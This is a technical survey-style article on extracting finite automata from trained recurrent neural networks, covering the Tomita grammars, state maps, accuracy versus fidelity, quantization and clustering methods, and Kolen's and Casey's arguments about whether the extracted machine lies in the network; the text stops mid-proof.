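# Extracting finite automata and executable code from trained recurrent networks

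## Recurrent networks, finite automata and what it means for them to match

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of real numbers from each step to the next. A finite automaton also reads a sequence one symbol at a time, but it carries forward a single state from a short, fixed list of states. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) point out in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* that Kleene and Minsky formalised finite automata in 1956 partly as a discrete model of neural networks.

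Since about 1990 researchers have also worked in the opposite direction, training a network and then looking for a small automaton (or, since 2024, a short program) that can stand in for it. This is useful because an engineer can draw a five-state automaton on paper, and an algorithm can decide whether two automata accept the same strings. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, separates two motives for doing this. Some people want a symbolic approximation of the network that they can feed to verification tools, so they only need the outputs to match. Others want to know how the network arranges its internal states, which matching outputs may not reveal.

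### The network as a state machine

An RNN has a start vector h₀, an update function g and an output function f. When it reads a symbol x, it replaces its hidden state h with h′ = g(h, x) and outputs f(h′). The hidden state must include everything the network carries from one step to the next, because otherwise the next state would not depend only on h and x. In a network with several layers, this means the vectors of all layers joined end to end. In an LSTM (long short-term memory, a common RNN design with an extra memory vector), the hidden state also includes that extra vector, called the cell state. With the hidden state defined this way, an RNN is a deterministic state machine, though possibly an infinite one, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) observe in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*.

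A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) fits the same description with a finite set of states. It has a start state q₀, a transition function δ that gives one next state for each state and symbol, and a label on each state, 1 for accept or 0 for reject.

Take the parity task: after each symbol, output 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd, and 0 otherwise. The DFA needs two states, *even* and *odd*. It starts in *even*, stays put on a 0 and switches on a 1. A network with a single hidden number can do the job too. Start it at h₀ = −0.5, let g be tanh(2h) on a 0 and tanh(−2h) on a 1, and output 1 whenever h is positive. (The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1 and keeps its sign.) On the string `1011` the two machines run like this:

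| Symbol read | 1s so far | Hidden state | Network output | DFA state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | −0.500 | 0 | even |
| 1 | 1 | 0.762 | 1 | odd |
| 0 | 1 | 0.909 | 1 | odd |
| 1 | 2 | −0.949 | 0 | even |
| 1 | 3 | 0.956 | 1 | odd |

The network is correct on strings of every length because the sign of its hidden state flips on each 1 and at no other time. In exact arithmetic, though, the hidden state never repeats, because its magnitude keeps increasing towards roughly 0.9575 without reaching it. This tiny network therefore has infinitely many reachable hidden states, meaning states that some input string leads to. (On a real computer, rounding stops the increase after about a dozen symbols.) All the positive states behave identically on every future input, and so do all the negative ones. Distinct internal states that behave identically in this way are called *redundant states*.

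### The Tomita grammars

Parity is too easy to be a serious benchmark, so the field has mostly used seven small regular languages that Tomita published in 1982. A regular language is one that some DFA recognises. If a language needs a rejecting state from which no continuation leads to acceptance, the state counts below include it.

| Grammar | Strings it accepts | Accepted | Rejected | States in smallest DFA |
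|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | `111` | `110` | 2 |
| 2 | `10` repeated any number of times | `1010` | `101` | 3 |
| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | `11100` | `1110` | 5 |
| 4 | no `000` anywhere | `00100` | `10001` | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | `0110` | `010` | 4 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | `00010` | `001` | 3 |
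| 7 | a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly empty | `001101` | `1010` | 5 |

Grammar 5 is the parity task applied to each symbol, so it needs two times two states. Grammar 3 has two versions that are easy to confuse, both of which need five states. The table gives the usual wording, but the regular expression that Weiss and colleagues give also rules out an odd run of 0s anywhere later in the string. For example, `100110` satisfies the wording but not the regular expression.

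The correct DFA for each of these grammars is known, so a researcher can check an extracted DFA against it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) give this as a reason for choosing the grammars in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, and note that real-world data may have no true DFA. The grammars are still in use, and *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports results on all seven.

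### Indistinguishable prefixes and the minimal DFA

Many DFAs recognise the same language. To single one out, call two prefixes u and v *indistinguishable* if, for every continuation z, the strings uz and vz are both in the language or both outside it. This is the Myhill–Nerode relation, and it depends only on the language. In grammar 5 the prefixes `0` and `1` are both rejected, but they are distinguishable because appending `0` to each gives `00`, which is accepted, and `10`, which is rejected. In the parity task `1` and `0111` are indistinguishable.

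The relation sorts all prefixes into classes. Any DFA for the language must send distinguishable prefixes to different states, because if two prefixes reach the same state, the DFA gives the same answer for both on every continuation. It therefore has at least as many states as there are classes. If there are finitely many classes, a DFA with exactly that many states exists. Its states are the classes, and on symbol x it moves from the class of u to the class of ux. The choice of u within the class doesn't matter, because if u and v are in the same class, no z can distinguish ux from vx; otherwise xz would distinguish u from v. Any other DFA for the language with the same number of states also has one state per class, so this *minimal DFA* is unique up to renaming the states. If there are infinitely many classes, as with the language of strings made of some number of 0s followed by equally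 many 1s, no DFA recognises the language.

A mechanical procedure can reduce a larger machine to the minimal one. Suppose a parity machine counts 1s modulo 4, using states 0, 1, 2 and 3. A `1` moves it to the next state (from 3 back to 0), and a `0` leaves it where it is. States 1 and 3 output 1.

To find redundant states, we first group the states by output, which gives {0, 2} and {1, 3}. We then check whether each symbol takes all members of a group to the same group. If it doesn't, we split the group and check again. Here, a `1` takes states 0 and 2 to states 1 and 3, which are both in {1, 3}, and takes states 1 and 3 to states 2 and 0, which are both in {0, 2}. A `0` leaves every state unchanged. No group needs splitting, so we merge each group into one state, which gives the even–odd machine.

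### Right about the language, wrong about the network

An extracted DFA can be judged by its *accuracy*, the share of test strings on which it gives the correct answer for the task, or by its *fidelity*, the share on which it gives the same answer as the network. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines both and shows that they diverge as soon as the network makes a mistake.

Suppose a network trained on parity classifies 960 of 1,000 test strings correctly. The two-state parity DFA classifies all 1,000 correctly, so its accuracy is 100%, but its fidelity is 96% because it disagrees with the network on the 40 strings the network gets wrong. A second DFA reproduces 30 of those 40 errors and is otherwise correct, which gives it an accuracy of 97% and a fidelity of 99%. The second DFA is the better description of the network, even though the first describes the language perfectly.

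Zhou concludes that these are different projects and should be judged differently. People who want a good, readable classifier should ignore fidelity, and people who want to understand the network should ignore accuracy. Rules that outperform the network don't help the second group, because they leave out how the network behaves. This seems right, and it changes how some well-known results look. Wang and colleagues trained a network on grammar 3 for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and extracted a fully correct DFA from it. On random strings of length 200, the network's accuracy was about 9%. (The table's heading labels the figures as errors, but the discussion treats them as accuracies.) A correct DFA agrees with the network only where the network is right, so the two agree on about 9% of those strings. Wang and colleagues count it as a success that extraction can outdo the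 source network, which it is if the goal is to recover the grammar rather than to understand the network.

The opposite case also occurs. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note that when the network and the DFA both score 100% on a test set, fidelity is trivially 100%. To get a more informative number, they flipped the labels of four training strings before training. Most fidelities stayed above 90%, but one type of network, the multiplicative-integration RNN, was still 99% accurate on grammar 7 while the DFA extracted from it matched only 40% of its answers. This was a single trial with one setting of the extraction method, so it illustrates how much accuracy and fidelity can differ but is not much evidence about that architecture.

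Test sets can also miss disagreements between the network and the extracted automaton. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses and got 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the network accepts `25.net`, which has no @ sign. A correct DFA for email addresses would have scored 100% on both accuracy and fidelity over those 2,000 strings, yet it would have disagreed with the network on `25.net`. So *output match*, the agreement of machine and network on outputs, can mean agreement on a test set or agreement on all strings, and the two can differ greatly. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata* does report accuracy and fidelity separately. On grammar 6, the network's accuracy is 99.89% and the extracted automaton's fidelity is 100%.

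### State maps

Fidelity, even perfect fidelity on all strings, concerns outputs only. To talk about the inside of the network one needs a link between its states and the automaton's. A *state map* is a function φ from the network's reachable hidden states to the states of the machine that satisfies three conditions:

- φ(h₀) = q₀, so the start states correspond.
- φ(g(h, x)) = δ(φ(h), x) for every reachable h and every symbol x. Updating the network and then translating gives the same state as translating first and then moving the machine.
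- The label of φ(h) equals f(h), so the outputs agree.

For the one-number parity network, the map sends positive h to *odd* and negative h to *even*. If a state map exists, the machine and the network agree on all strings, because the second condition keeps their states matched from the start and the third makes every output equal.

For a minimal DFA, this is not the stronger notion needed to answer the internal question, because the converse implication also holds.

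If a network and a minimal DFA agree on all strings, there is a state map from the network's reachable hidden states to the DFA's states.

**Proof.** Every reachable hidden state h is the state the network is in after reading some string w. Let φ(h) be the state the DFA is in after reading the same w. The only thing that could go wrong is that two strings u and v lead the network to the same h but lead the DFA to different states. Suppose they do lead the network to the same h. Then for every continuation z the network gives the same answer on uz and vz, because from h onwards it does the same thing. The DFA agrees with the network, so it too gives the same answer on uz and vz, for every z. In a minimal DFA two states that no continuation can tell apart are one state. So φ is well defined. The empty string gives the first condition, reading one more symbol on both sides gives the second,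 and agreement on outputs gives the third. ∎

If a network's outputs exactly match those of a minimal DFA, its hidden states must map onto the DFA's states, so reporting that such a map exists adds nothing.

The proof requires the machine to be minimal. The one-number network and the modulo-4 machine also agree on all strings, yet no state map connects them. After `00` and after `11` the network is in the same hidden state, −0.909, while the modulo-4 machine is in state 0 after one and state 2 after the other. Since agreement on all strings guarantees a map only onto the minimal machine, a map onto a machine with redundant states would be a substantive finding about the network.

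### What a bare map leaves open

A contrived network shows the gap. It starts at h₀ = 0 and updates by h′ = (h + x)/2. In binary, h is then the input string reversed and placed after the point, so the input `11` gives 0.11, or three quarters. The output function returns 1 if this expansion contains an odd number of 1s. This network solves parity perfectly, so by the claim above it has a state map to the even–odd DFA. But the update only stores the input, and the output function computes the parity. Even and odd states are mixed together at every scale, because changing a very distant binary digit barely changes h but switches its class.

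A state map is simple if the hidden states that belong to one DFA state form a tight cluster, or at least a region that a plain boundary separates from the others. Marzouk calls the expectation that they do the "clustering hypothesis", and many extraction methods depend on it. An ordinary network's output function is a linear threshold, which rules out the perverse construction for parity, where output and state are the same thing. The threshold gives less protection on grammar 5, because it separates only the one accepting state from the three rejecting ones. Those three differ only in how the network behaves on later symbols, so the boundaries between them can be as complicated as the update function allows.

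In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied about 500 networks, each trained on a different random regular language whose minimal DFA had up to 14 states. They fitted decoders, small classifiers that predict the minimal DFA's current state from the network's hidden state. Linear decoders did as well as nonlinear ones, but neither did very well, and accuracy was lower for larger DFAs. Decoding improved when they merged a few DFA states into "superstates", and they conclude that the networks represent a coarser version of the minimal DFA.

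The claim above casts some doubt on that reading. For any two states of a minimal DFA, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other, so a network that had merged them would misclassify some string. Either these networks were not exact (training only had to reach a threshold accuracy), or their hidden states kept the distinction and the decoders failed to recover it.

Correspondences also differ in whether they survive a disturbance to the network's state. Reducing the one-number network's state from 0.762 to 0.262 leaves it positive. The network still gives correct outputs, and the state's magnitude returns to near 0.9575 within a few symbols. In the perverse network, adding one millionth to the state can make the next answer wrong. The formal definition doesn't capture this difference because it covers only reachable states, and a disturbed state is usually not reachable.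 Detecting the difference requires intervening on the hidden state, as direct tests of internal correspondence do.

A network may keep several internal states where the minimal DFA has one, and an extraction method has to keep these redundant states or discard them. In their 2017 experiments, Wang and colleagues clustered the hidden states and then minimized the result, which removed the redundant clusters. Merrill and Tsilivis merge two states only if they have the same label and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction. This would preserve redundancy that is visible in the vectors, but they too can finish with a minimization step. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024) compared extraction by quantization (dividing the hidden-state space into cells) with extraction by queries on the Tomita grammars. The accuracies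 were similar, but the numbers of states differed noticeably. Accuracy alone can't show whether the extra states were in the network or came from how the method divided the space. L*, the query-learning algorithm that Weiss and colleagues adapted, proposes only minimal DFAs, so the machine it returns has no redundant states however many the network has.

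## Dividing the hidden-state space into regions: the Tomita experiments of the 1990s

The most direct way to extract a finite automaton from a trained network is to look at where its hidden vectors lie. If they fall into a few well-separated groups, each group can serve as a state. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, looked for such groups in Elman's simple recurrent network, whose hidden layer receives its own previous values along with each new symbol.

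Cleeremans and colleagues trained a network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from Reber's 1967 grammar, a small diagram of nodes joined by lettered arrows. Each of the five letters appears on two arrows, and which letters can come next depends on the arrow, so the latest letter alone isn't enough to predict the next one. After 60,000 training strings, they tested the network on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical. They counted a string as accepted if the output unit for the actual next letter was above 0.3 at every step. The network classified every string correctly, and it also predicted correctly throughout strings of more than 100 letters.

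A clustering program then grouped the hidden vectors by similarity. Vectors for the same node of the grammar fell into the same cluster, whichever letter had led there. Within each cluster, though, the vectors formed subgroups according to the path taken. At one node, strings ending in `VV`, `PS`, `XS` and `SXS` had separate subgroups. These subgroups are redundant states, because the same continuations are legal after all of them.

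Even the coarse match between clusters and nodes depended on the network being small, and networks with more hidden units than the task needed could pass the same acceptance tests without it. The leftover path information could also be useful. When Cleeremans and colleagues limited the strings to eight letters and trained a 15-unit network on 21 of the 43 legal strings, the network learned to use small differences between paths to predict which letters could still follow near the limit. These results were early evidence that a network can answer correctly without the tidy clusters that extraction relies on.

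### One matrix per symbol

Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, went on from clusters to complete automata, using a different kind of network. In an ordinary, or first-order, network, each new hidden value comes from a weighted sum of the old hidden values plus a weighted sum of the inputs:

h′ᵢ = g( Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼ + Σₖ Yᵢₖ xₖ )

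In a second-order network each weight multiplies a hidden unit and an input unit together:

h′ᵢ = g( Σⱼ Σₖ Wᵢⱼₖ hⱼ xₖ )

Here g is a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The input xₖ is 1 for the current symbol and 0 for the others, so only one value of k contributes to the sum. The update is then h′ = g(Wₓh), with a separate matrix Wₓ for each symbol x, much as a DFA has a separate column of transitions for each symbol.

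Parity shows why second-order connections help. A `1` has to turn even into odd and odd into even, but in a first-order network a symbol can only add a fixed amount to each unit's weighted sum. No such network can solve parity with only two hidden vectors. It needs more, which it can get, for instance, by also keeping track of the last symbol. A second-order network can use a matrix that swaps the two states.

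*Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, a companion paper by Giles, Miller and colleagues, reports that first-order networks yielded the same automata as second-order ones in preliminary tests but converged less often and more slowly. At about the same time, Watrous and Kuhn also worked with second-order networks in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, using their own extraction method.

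The companion paper's main test used a random grammar with a ten-state minimal DFA, and the experimenters did not look at the grammar until they had guessed what it was. They trained two networks with six hidden units and two with ten on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order. Three of the four converged. Extraction produced the same ten-state DFA from one ten-unit network and, at three different settings, from the six-unit network that had converged. The other settings gave DFAs that were all different and usually had more than 100 states, so Giles and colleagues chose the small, recurring one, which was correct. The networks themselves misclassified some of the 65,535 strings of length up to 15, usually less than 1%.

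### From cells to an automaton

*Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) gives the fullest account of the procedure, which works on any network whose hidden values have a fixed range.

1. Cut the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With N units this divides the space into qᴺ boxes, or cells.
2. Make the cell that contains the start vector h₀ the start state of the DFA. Label it accepting if a designated response unit is above 0.5.
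3. Feed each symbol to the network from h₀ and note which cell the new vector lands in. If the search has not met that cell before, create a state for it and put the vector in a queue. Otherwise just record the transition.
4. Take the next vector from the queue and do the same (this is a breadth-first search). The first vector to reach a cell defines all the transitions out of it, and the search ignores any later arrivals.
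5. Stop when the queue is empty, then minimize the DFA.
6. Repeat for q = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and keep the first DFA that classifies every training string correctly.

The procedure can fail to produce a state map at step 4, because the search checks only one vector per cell and assumes that the cell's other vectors move to the same next state.

A two-unit parity network shows what can happen. Its hidden state is a pair (a, b), which starts at (0.25, 0.75), and it outputs 1 when a is above 0.5. On a `0` the update is a′ = g(4a − 4b) and b′ = g(4b − 4a). On a `1` the two formulas change places. This is the earlier one-number network in second-order form, because a − b takes exactly the values that the single hidden number took. With q = 5 there are 25 cells, and the search visits three of them:

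| Vector explored | Its cell | On `0` | On `1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.250, 0.750) | A, reject | (0.119, 0.881), new cell B | (0.881, 0.119), new cell C |
| (0.119, 0.881) | B, reject | (0.045, 0.955), cell B | (0.955, 0.045), cell C |
| (0.881, 0.119) | C, accept | (0.955, 0.045), cell C | (0.045, 0.955), cell B |

A and B have the same label and the same transitions, so minimization merges them and returns the even–odd DFA. With q = 2 the search finds two cells, and with q = 10 it finds five, which minimization again reduces to two. The network is the same each time, so the number of states before minimization depends partly on the grid.

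If the network starts at (0.45, 0.55) instead, it still solves parity on every string, because a − b still changes sign on each `1` and at no other time. With q = 3, however, the start vector lies in the middle cell, where both values are between one third and two thirds. A `0` takes it to (0.401, 0.599) and a `1` takes it to (0.599, 0.401), which are both in the middle cell too. The search therefore reaches no other cell and returns a single state that rejects every string. It finds the correct machine with q = 4 but fails again with q = 5, even though the grid is finer, because the true boundary between even and odd runs through the midpoint, where an even q puts a cut and an odd q doesn't.

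### Choosing q

Step 6 would discard the one-state machine, since it gets training strings wrong. To find out how well this rule works in general, Omlin and Giles took a random language with a ten-state minimal DFA and trained 25 networks, each with eight hidden units, on each of five training sets. From every network they extracted DFAs with q from 2 to 10 and threw out those that misclassified a training string. The average error rates on 1,000 random strings of length 1,000 were:

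| Training strings | Networks | First consistent DFA | Other consistent DFAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

The first consistent DFA was also always the smallest. With 50 training strings it did slightly worse than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Omlin and Giles conclude that larger DFAs overfit the training data. Their rule of choosing the first consistent DFA looks sound for someone who wants the grammar.

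The rule is a strange one for someone who wants to understand the network, because it compares the DFA with the task's labels and never with the network's answers on new strings. In the top row, the networks err on 4.59% of strings and the chosen DFAs on 0.02%, so on average the two must disagree on at least 4.57% of strings. The rejected DFAs have almost the same error rate as the networks. If they also err on the same strings, the rule rejects the DFAs that better describe the networks. The error rates alone don't show whether they do, and the similarity in the top row may be a coincidence, because the rates are much further apart on strings of length 100 (4.61% for the networks and 2.00% for the rejected DFAs).

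### The explosion of cells

With q = 2, the coarsest grid possible, eight units give 2⁸ = 256 cells and 50 units give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The search only visits cells that some string reaches, so a large total isn't a problem in itself. The number of cells that the vectors for one DFA state spread over matters more. In the parity example, they settle into a single cell. In a large network, path information of the kind that Cleeremans and colleagues saw can move a few of the 50 values across the midpoint, and every new combination counts as a new state.

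Weiss and colleagues ran the procedure with q = 2 on their own networks, the smallest of which had 50 hidden units, and stopped it after 1,000 seconds. That was not enough time to complete a DFA. The unfinished machines often had more than 60,000 states, even though the target languages had minimal DFAs of ten states or fewer. An unfinished machine has no transitions out of the cells still in the queue, and a long string almost always runs into one of those, so coverage of strings of length 1,000 was close to zero. (Their own method, which queries the network, returned small and accurate DFAs from the same networks within 30 seconds.)

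The unfinished machines were often more than 99% accurate on the strings they covered. Weiss and colleagues suggest either that quantization may be expressive enough to describe the network's state space, or that the grid may be so fine that every vector the search explored had its own cell. In the second case, the machine is just a record of the network's runs, and it would agree with the network even if the network had nothing like a finite set of states. The 99% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the network's internal organisation.

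### Clusters instead of a grid

Unlike a grid, the k-means algorithm bases the regions on where the hidden vectors are. It places K centres in the space, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The number of regions is K, however many hidden units there are.

Both Weiss and colleagues and Wang and colleagues credit k-means extraction to a 1993 paper by Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, *Learning Finite State Machines with Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*. Omlin and Giles, however, say that Zeng and colleagues fixed the discrete states before training. The network classified strings with a step function instead of the sigmoid, and used the smooth sigmoid only to compute weight updates. A network built this way has finitely many hidden states. Omlin and Giles grant that it generalised better,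 but object that a DFA an ordinary network learns easily may be harder to learn under this restriction.

K-means requires choosing K before extraction starts. If K is smaller than the number of states in the minimal DFA, the result can't be correct. Even if K is only slightly too small, vectors that belong to different states share a cluster, and the same symbol then seems to lead from that cluster to two different clusters. Weiss and colleagues point out that neither the grid nor k-means has a way to detect this and refine the division. They tried k-means with up to 100 clusters on two networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses. The best DFAs roughly followed the nesting to depth 3 but also accepted some unbalanced strings. On their email-address network, k-means returned a DFA that rejected every string.

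### The Tomita grammars again

Wang and colleagues went back to second-order networks and the Tomita grammars to measure how reliable k-means extraction is. For each grammar, they trained ten networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols. They gave each network a different random start vector, partly to answer Kolen's (1994) objection that extraction is sensitive to initial conditions. They then extracted a DFA from every network for each K from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per grammar.

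When vectors in the same cluster led to different clusters on the same input symbol, Wang and colleagues kept the most frequent transition and discarded the others. This majority vote serves the same purpose as Omlin and Giles's first-vector rule. The share of discarded transitions would directly measure how far the clusters are from a state map, but they measured success by accuracy, counting an extraction as correct if the DFA classified every test string correctly.

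By that standard, an average of 75% of extractions succeeded across the grammars. Grammar 1 was the easiest, with 100% success, and grammar 3 the hardest, with 50%. Most failures occurred when K was small. With fewer than 8 clusters, the results were poor and erratic on every grammar except 1 and 2.

The length limit caused part of the trouble. The training strings all had at least three symbols, and the extracted DFAs had extra states that enforced this minimum. For grammars 3, 4 and 7, the extracted DFAs had 6, 5 and 7 states, while Tomita's have 5, 4 and 5. Some of the "correct" DFAs therefore differ from Tomita's on very short strings, which the test set leaves out.

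Wang and colleagues also extracted DFAs at intervals during training:

| Grammar | First checkpoint with a correct DFA | Network's accuracy on short strings at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | epoch 90 | 98% |
| 2 | epoch 300 | 91% |
| 3 | epoch 10 | 99% |
| 4 | epoch 40 | 100% |
| 5 | epoch 800 | 100% |
| 6 | epoch 210 | 100% |
| 7 | epoch 60 | 99% |

(For grammars 1, 2, 6 and 7 the accuracies are on training strings, for the others on test strings. Some earlier entries are hard to believe. The grammar 6 network has an accuracy of exactly 0% at three checkpoints, which on a yes-or-no task means getting every string wrong.)

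For four of the seven grammars, extraction produced a correct DFA before the network could classify even all the short strings correctly. On grammar 4, at epoch 70, the network classified every short test string correctly and the extracted DFA was also correct, but the network's accuracy on random strings of length 200 was 0.78%. Fewer than one in ten million such strings avoid `000`, so nearly all of them should be rejected, and the network must have accepted almost all of them. The correct DFA therefore agreed with the network on the short test strings but disagreed with it on almost all of the long ones.

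On grammar 3, extraction from a five-unit network failed for every K, while most values of K worked for networks with more than 20 units. This seems to contradict Cleeremans and colleagues, who found that clusters matched the grammar's nodes only when the network had few hidden units. Both results can hold if a larger network keeps different DFA states further apart and also splits each state into more subgroups. K-means with a large K would then find the subgroups as separate clusters, and minimization would merge them again.

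### Inputs from an infinite alphabet

All of these methods try every symbol or count transitions for every symbol, so they need a finite alphabet. A network that reads measurements or word vectors doesn't have one. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), extends extraction to such networks by labelling each transition with a range of inputs instead of a single symbol. ("Passive" means that the algorithm works from recorded runs and asks the network nothing further.)

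The user divides the possible inputs into a few classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. The algorithm arranges the recorded runs in a tree that branches by input class. At each node, it stores the smallest box (one interval per hidden unit) that contains the hidden vectors of all runs at that node. It then applies Merrill and Tsilivis's criterion to the centres of the boxes, merging nodes that have the same label and similar directions. The merged automaton accepts every recorded run that the network accepted, but it may also accept strings that the network rejects.

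Slimi and colleagues tested this on the usual Tomita grammars and on a version that replaces one symbol with numbers from 0 to 10 and the other with negative numbers down to −10. Fidelity was 100% on all seven grammars in both versions. The automata had 1, 2, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4 states, which are the sizes of the minimal DFAs if the rejecting state that some of them need is not counted. These figures replace those in an earlier workshop version of the paper, which were affected by programming errors.

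On grammar 6, the automaton's perfect fidelity to the network and the network's accuracy of 99.89% were probably measured on different sets of strings. If the three-state automaton is the correct DFA, it disagrees with the network on every string the network misclassifies, so its fidelity would be below 100% on any set containing such strings.

The user still has to choose a merging threshold and a division of the inputs into classes in advance, although the method needs no grid or K. If the network accepts one run and rejects another with the same sequence of input classes, the division is too coarse, and the user has to start again with a finer one. In the numerical Tomita languages, only the sign of each number matters within the allowed range, so a suitable division is known beforehand. This won't usually be true of real measurements.

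## The dispute over whether the finite machine is in the network or in the partition

Each of these methods requires the user to choose the number of intervals q, the number of clusters K or a merging threshold. The extracted machine can change with that choice, so some of its structure might come from the partition (the division of the hidden-state space into regions) rather than from the network. In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen argued that this happens and that some extracted machines are illusions.

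### Kolen's argument

Kolen starts from the definition of a state in automata theory. Two configurations of a system are the same state only if they produce the same outputs for every possible future input. (The Myhill–Nerode relation applies the same test to prefixes.) The argument then goes as follows:

1. A hidden state is a vector of real numbers, and extraction methods group vectors by where they lie.
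2. In some networks, nearby vectors move apart exponentially while remaining inside a bounded set. This is called sensitivity to initial conditions, and it is one of the marks of chaos.
3. In such a network, a region will contain vectors with different future outputs, however small the region is. By the definition, the region is not a state.
4. An observer who only sees regions will find that the same region sometimes leads to one region and sometimes to another. The network is deterministic, but the machine looks random, and its states depend on how finely the observer measures.

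To show that this can happen, Kolen used a network with three hidden units that reads no input and outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from 1,000 vectors inside a ball of radius 0.01. The vectors first fell on both sides of the output threshold at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole set the dynamics confine them to.

A simpler example, also one of Kolen's, is the map that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so that 0.6 goes to 0.2. Suppose the observer writes L when the number is below one half and R otherwise. Two starting points that differ by 0.0001 give:

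| Step | First run | Second run | Gap | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | 0.0001 | L, L |
| 4 | 0.8000 | 0.8016 | 0.0016 | R, R |
| 8 | 0.8000 | 0.8256 | 0.0256 | R, R |
| 10 | 0.2000 | 0.3024 | 0.1024 | L, L |
| 11 | 0.4000 | 0.6048 | 0.2048 | L, R |

The labels match for eleven readings and then differ. If the second run starts at 0.3000001, a thousand times closer, they still differ, but not until step 22.

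The partition also determines which machine the observer finds. With a cut at one half, the labels are the binary digits of the starting number. For a random start, they look like fair coin flips, and a machine with one state and two equally likely transitions describes them completely. Kolen's figure divides the interval into thirds instead. Doubling takes the first third to the first or second, the second to the third or first, and the third to the second or third, so the observer needs three states. Both machines describe their labels correctly, but the map itself has infinitely many states, because any two different numbers eventually get different labels.

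Neither Omlin and Giles's first-vector rule nor Wang and colleagues' majority vote would have revealed this, because both return a DFA whether or not the network has finitely many states. Kolen adds that distinguishing a random machine with few states from a deterministic one with many is probably intractable.

How much this matters for a trained network is less clear. Kolen's network is a demonstration with no input and no language to recognise. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, 1995) cites a result that two recurrent units are enough for chaos, but that doesn't show that training tends to produce it. If a network agrees with a minimal DFA on all strings, each hidden vector it reaches can be mapped to a DFA state. Vectors that map to the same state may still move apart, but they will never give different outputs on the same further input.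 The partition can still be wrong, but the network does contain the finite machine. The argument is stronger when the only evidence of agreement is a test set, as is usual.

Kolen also accepts that the objection is irrelevant to an engineer who trains a network to obtain an automaton and then discards the network. Zhou later drew the same distinction between wanting a good classifier and wanting to understand the network.

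### What an observer can choose

In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, Kolen and Pollack (1993) make the broader claim that even the kind of machine a system resembles depends on the observer. They imagine a dot on a spinning wheel. At regular intervals an observer writes r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left, and calls each run of r's followed by a run of l's a sentence. A dot that turns once every 8.5 readings gives runs of four and occasionally five. The two runs in a sentence never differ in length by more than one.

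Kolen and Pollack then collect the sentences from wheels of every speed. Recognizing the resulting language requires matching two counts of unlimited size, which no DFA can do. The language is *context-free*, the next class up in Chomsky's hierarchy. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, without changing the wheels, the sentences have three runs of nearly equal length and the language is *context-sensitive*, one class higher.

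In the two-region case, a wheel with a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences, so its language is finite and a DFA can recognise it. The complexity comes from pooling the wheels, which one might raise as an objection. Kolen and Pollack answer it by describing a single system in which a chaotic component slowly varies the speed, and they get the same two classes from it. They also reject the reply that the angle and speed together act as a stack, the memory a context-free recogniser uses, because nothing can push arbitrary symbols onto it or take them off.

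The argument is aimed at cognitive science, where researchers ask what class of grammar the mind uses, and it works better there than against automaton extraction. An experimenter who trains a network on a Tomita grammar fixes the input symbols and the acceptance threshold in advance. The network's behaviour then determines the number of classes of indistinguishable prefixes. Measuring a different output will give a different machine, because it changes which behaviour is being modelled. The observer can still choose how to partition the hidden-state space, but some partitions are demonstrably wrong because they group vectors that lead to different outputs for some later input.

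### Casey's theorem

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, gives a condition under which the finite machine belongs to the network. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a chapter section on discrete-time recurrent networks, the result is that a network that robustly performs a DFA's computation must organise its state space into disjoint closed regions with nonempty interiors, which correspond to the DFA's states. A region with a nonempty interior contains at least a small ball, so it can't consist only of scattered points.

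"Robustly" means despite noise that may move the hidden state by any distance less than some fixed ε after every update. The accepting hidden states form one closed set and the rejecting ones another, and the network must end in the correct set for every string, whatever the noise.

A short argument shows why noise forces such regions to exist. For each state q of the minimal DFA, let S(q) be the set of all hidden states that the network can reach, with disturbances, on strings that take the DFA to q. (The start vector may be disturbed too.)

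- **Each set contains a ball of radius ε**, because the last disturbance can put the hidden state anywhere within ε of where the update left it.
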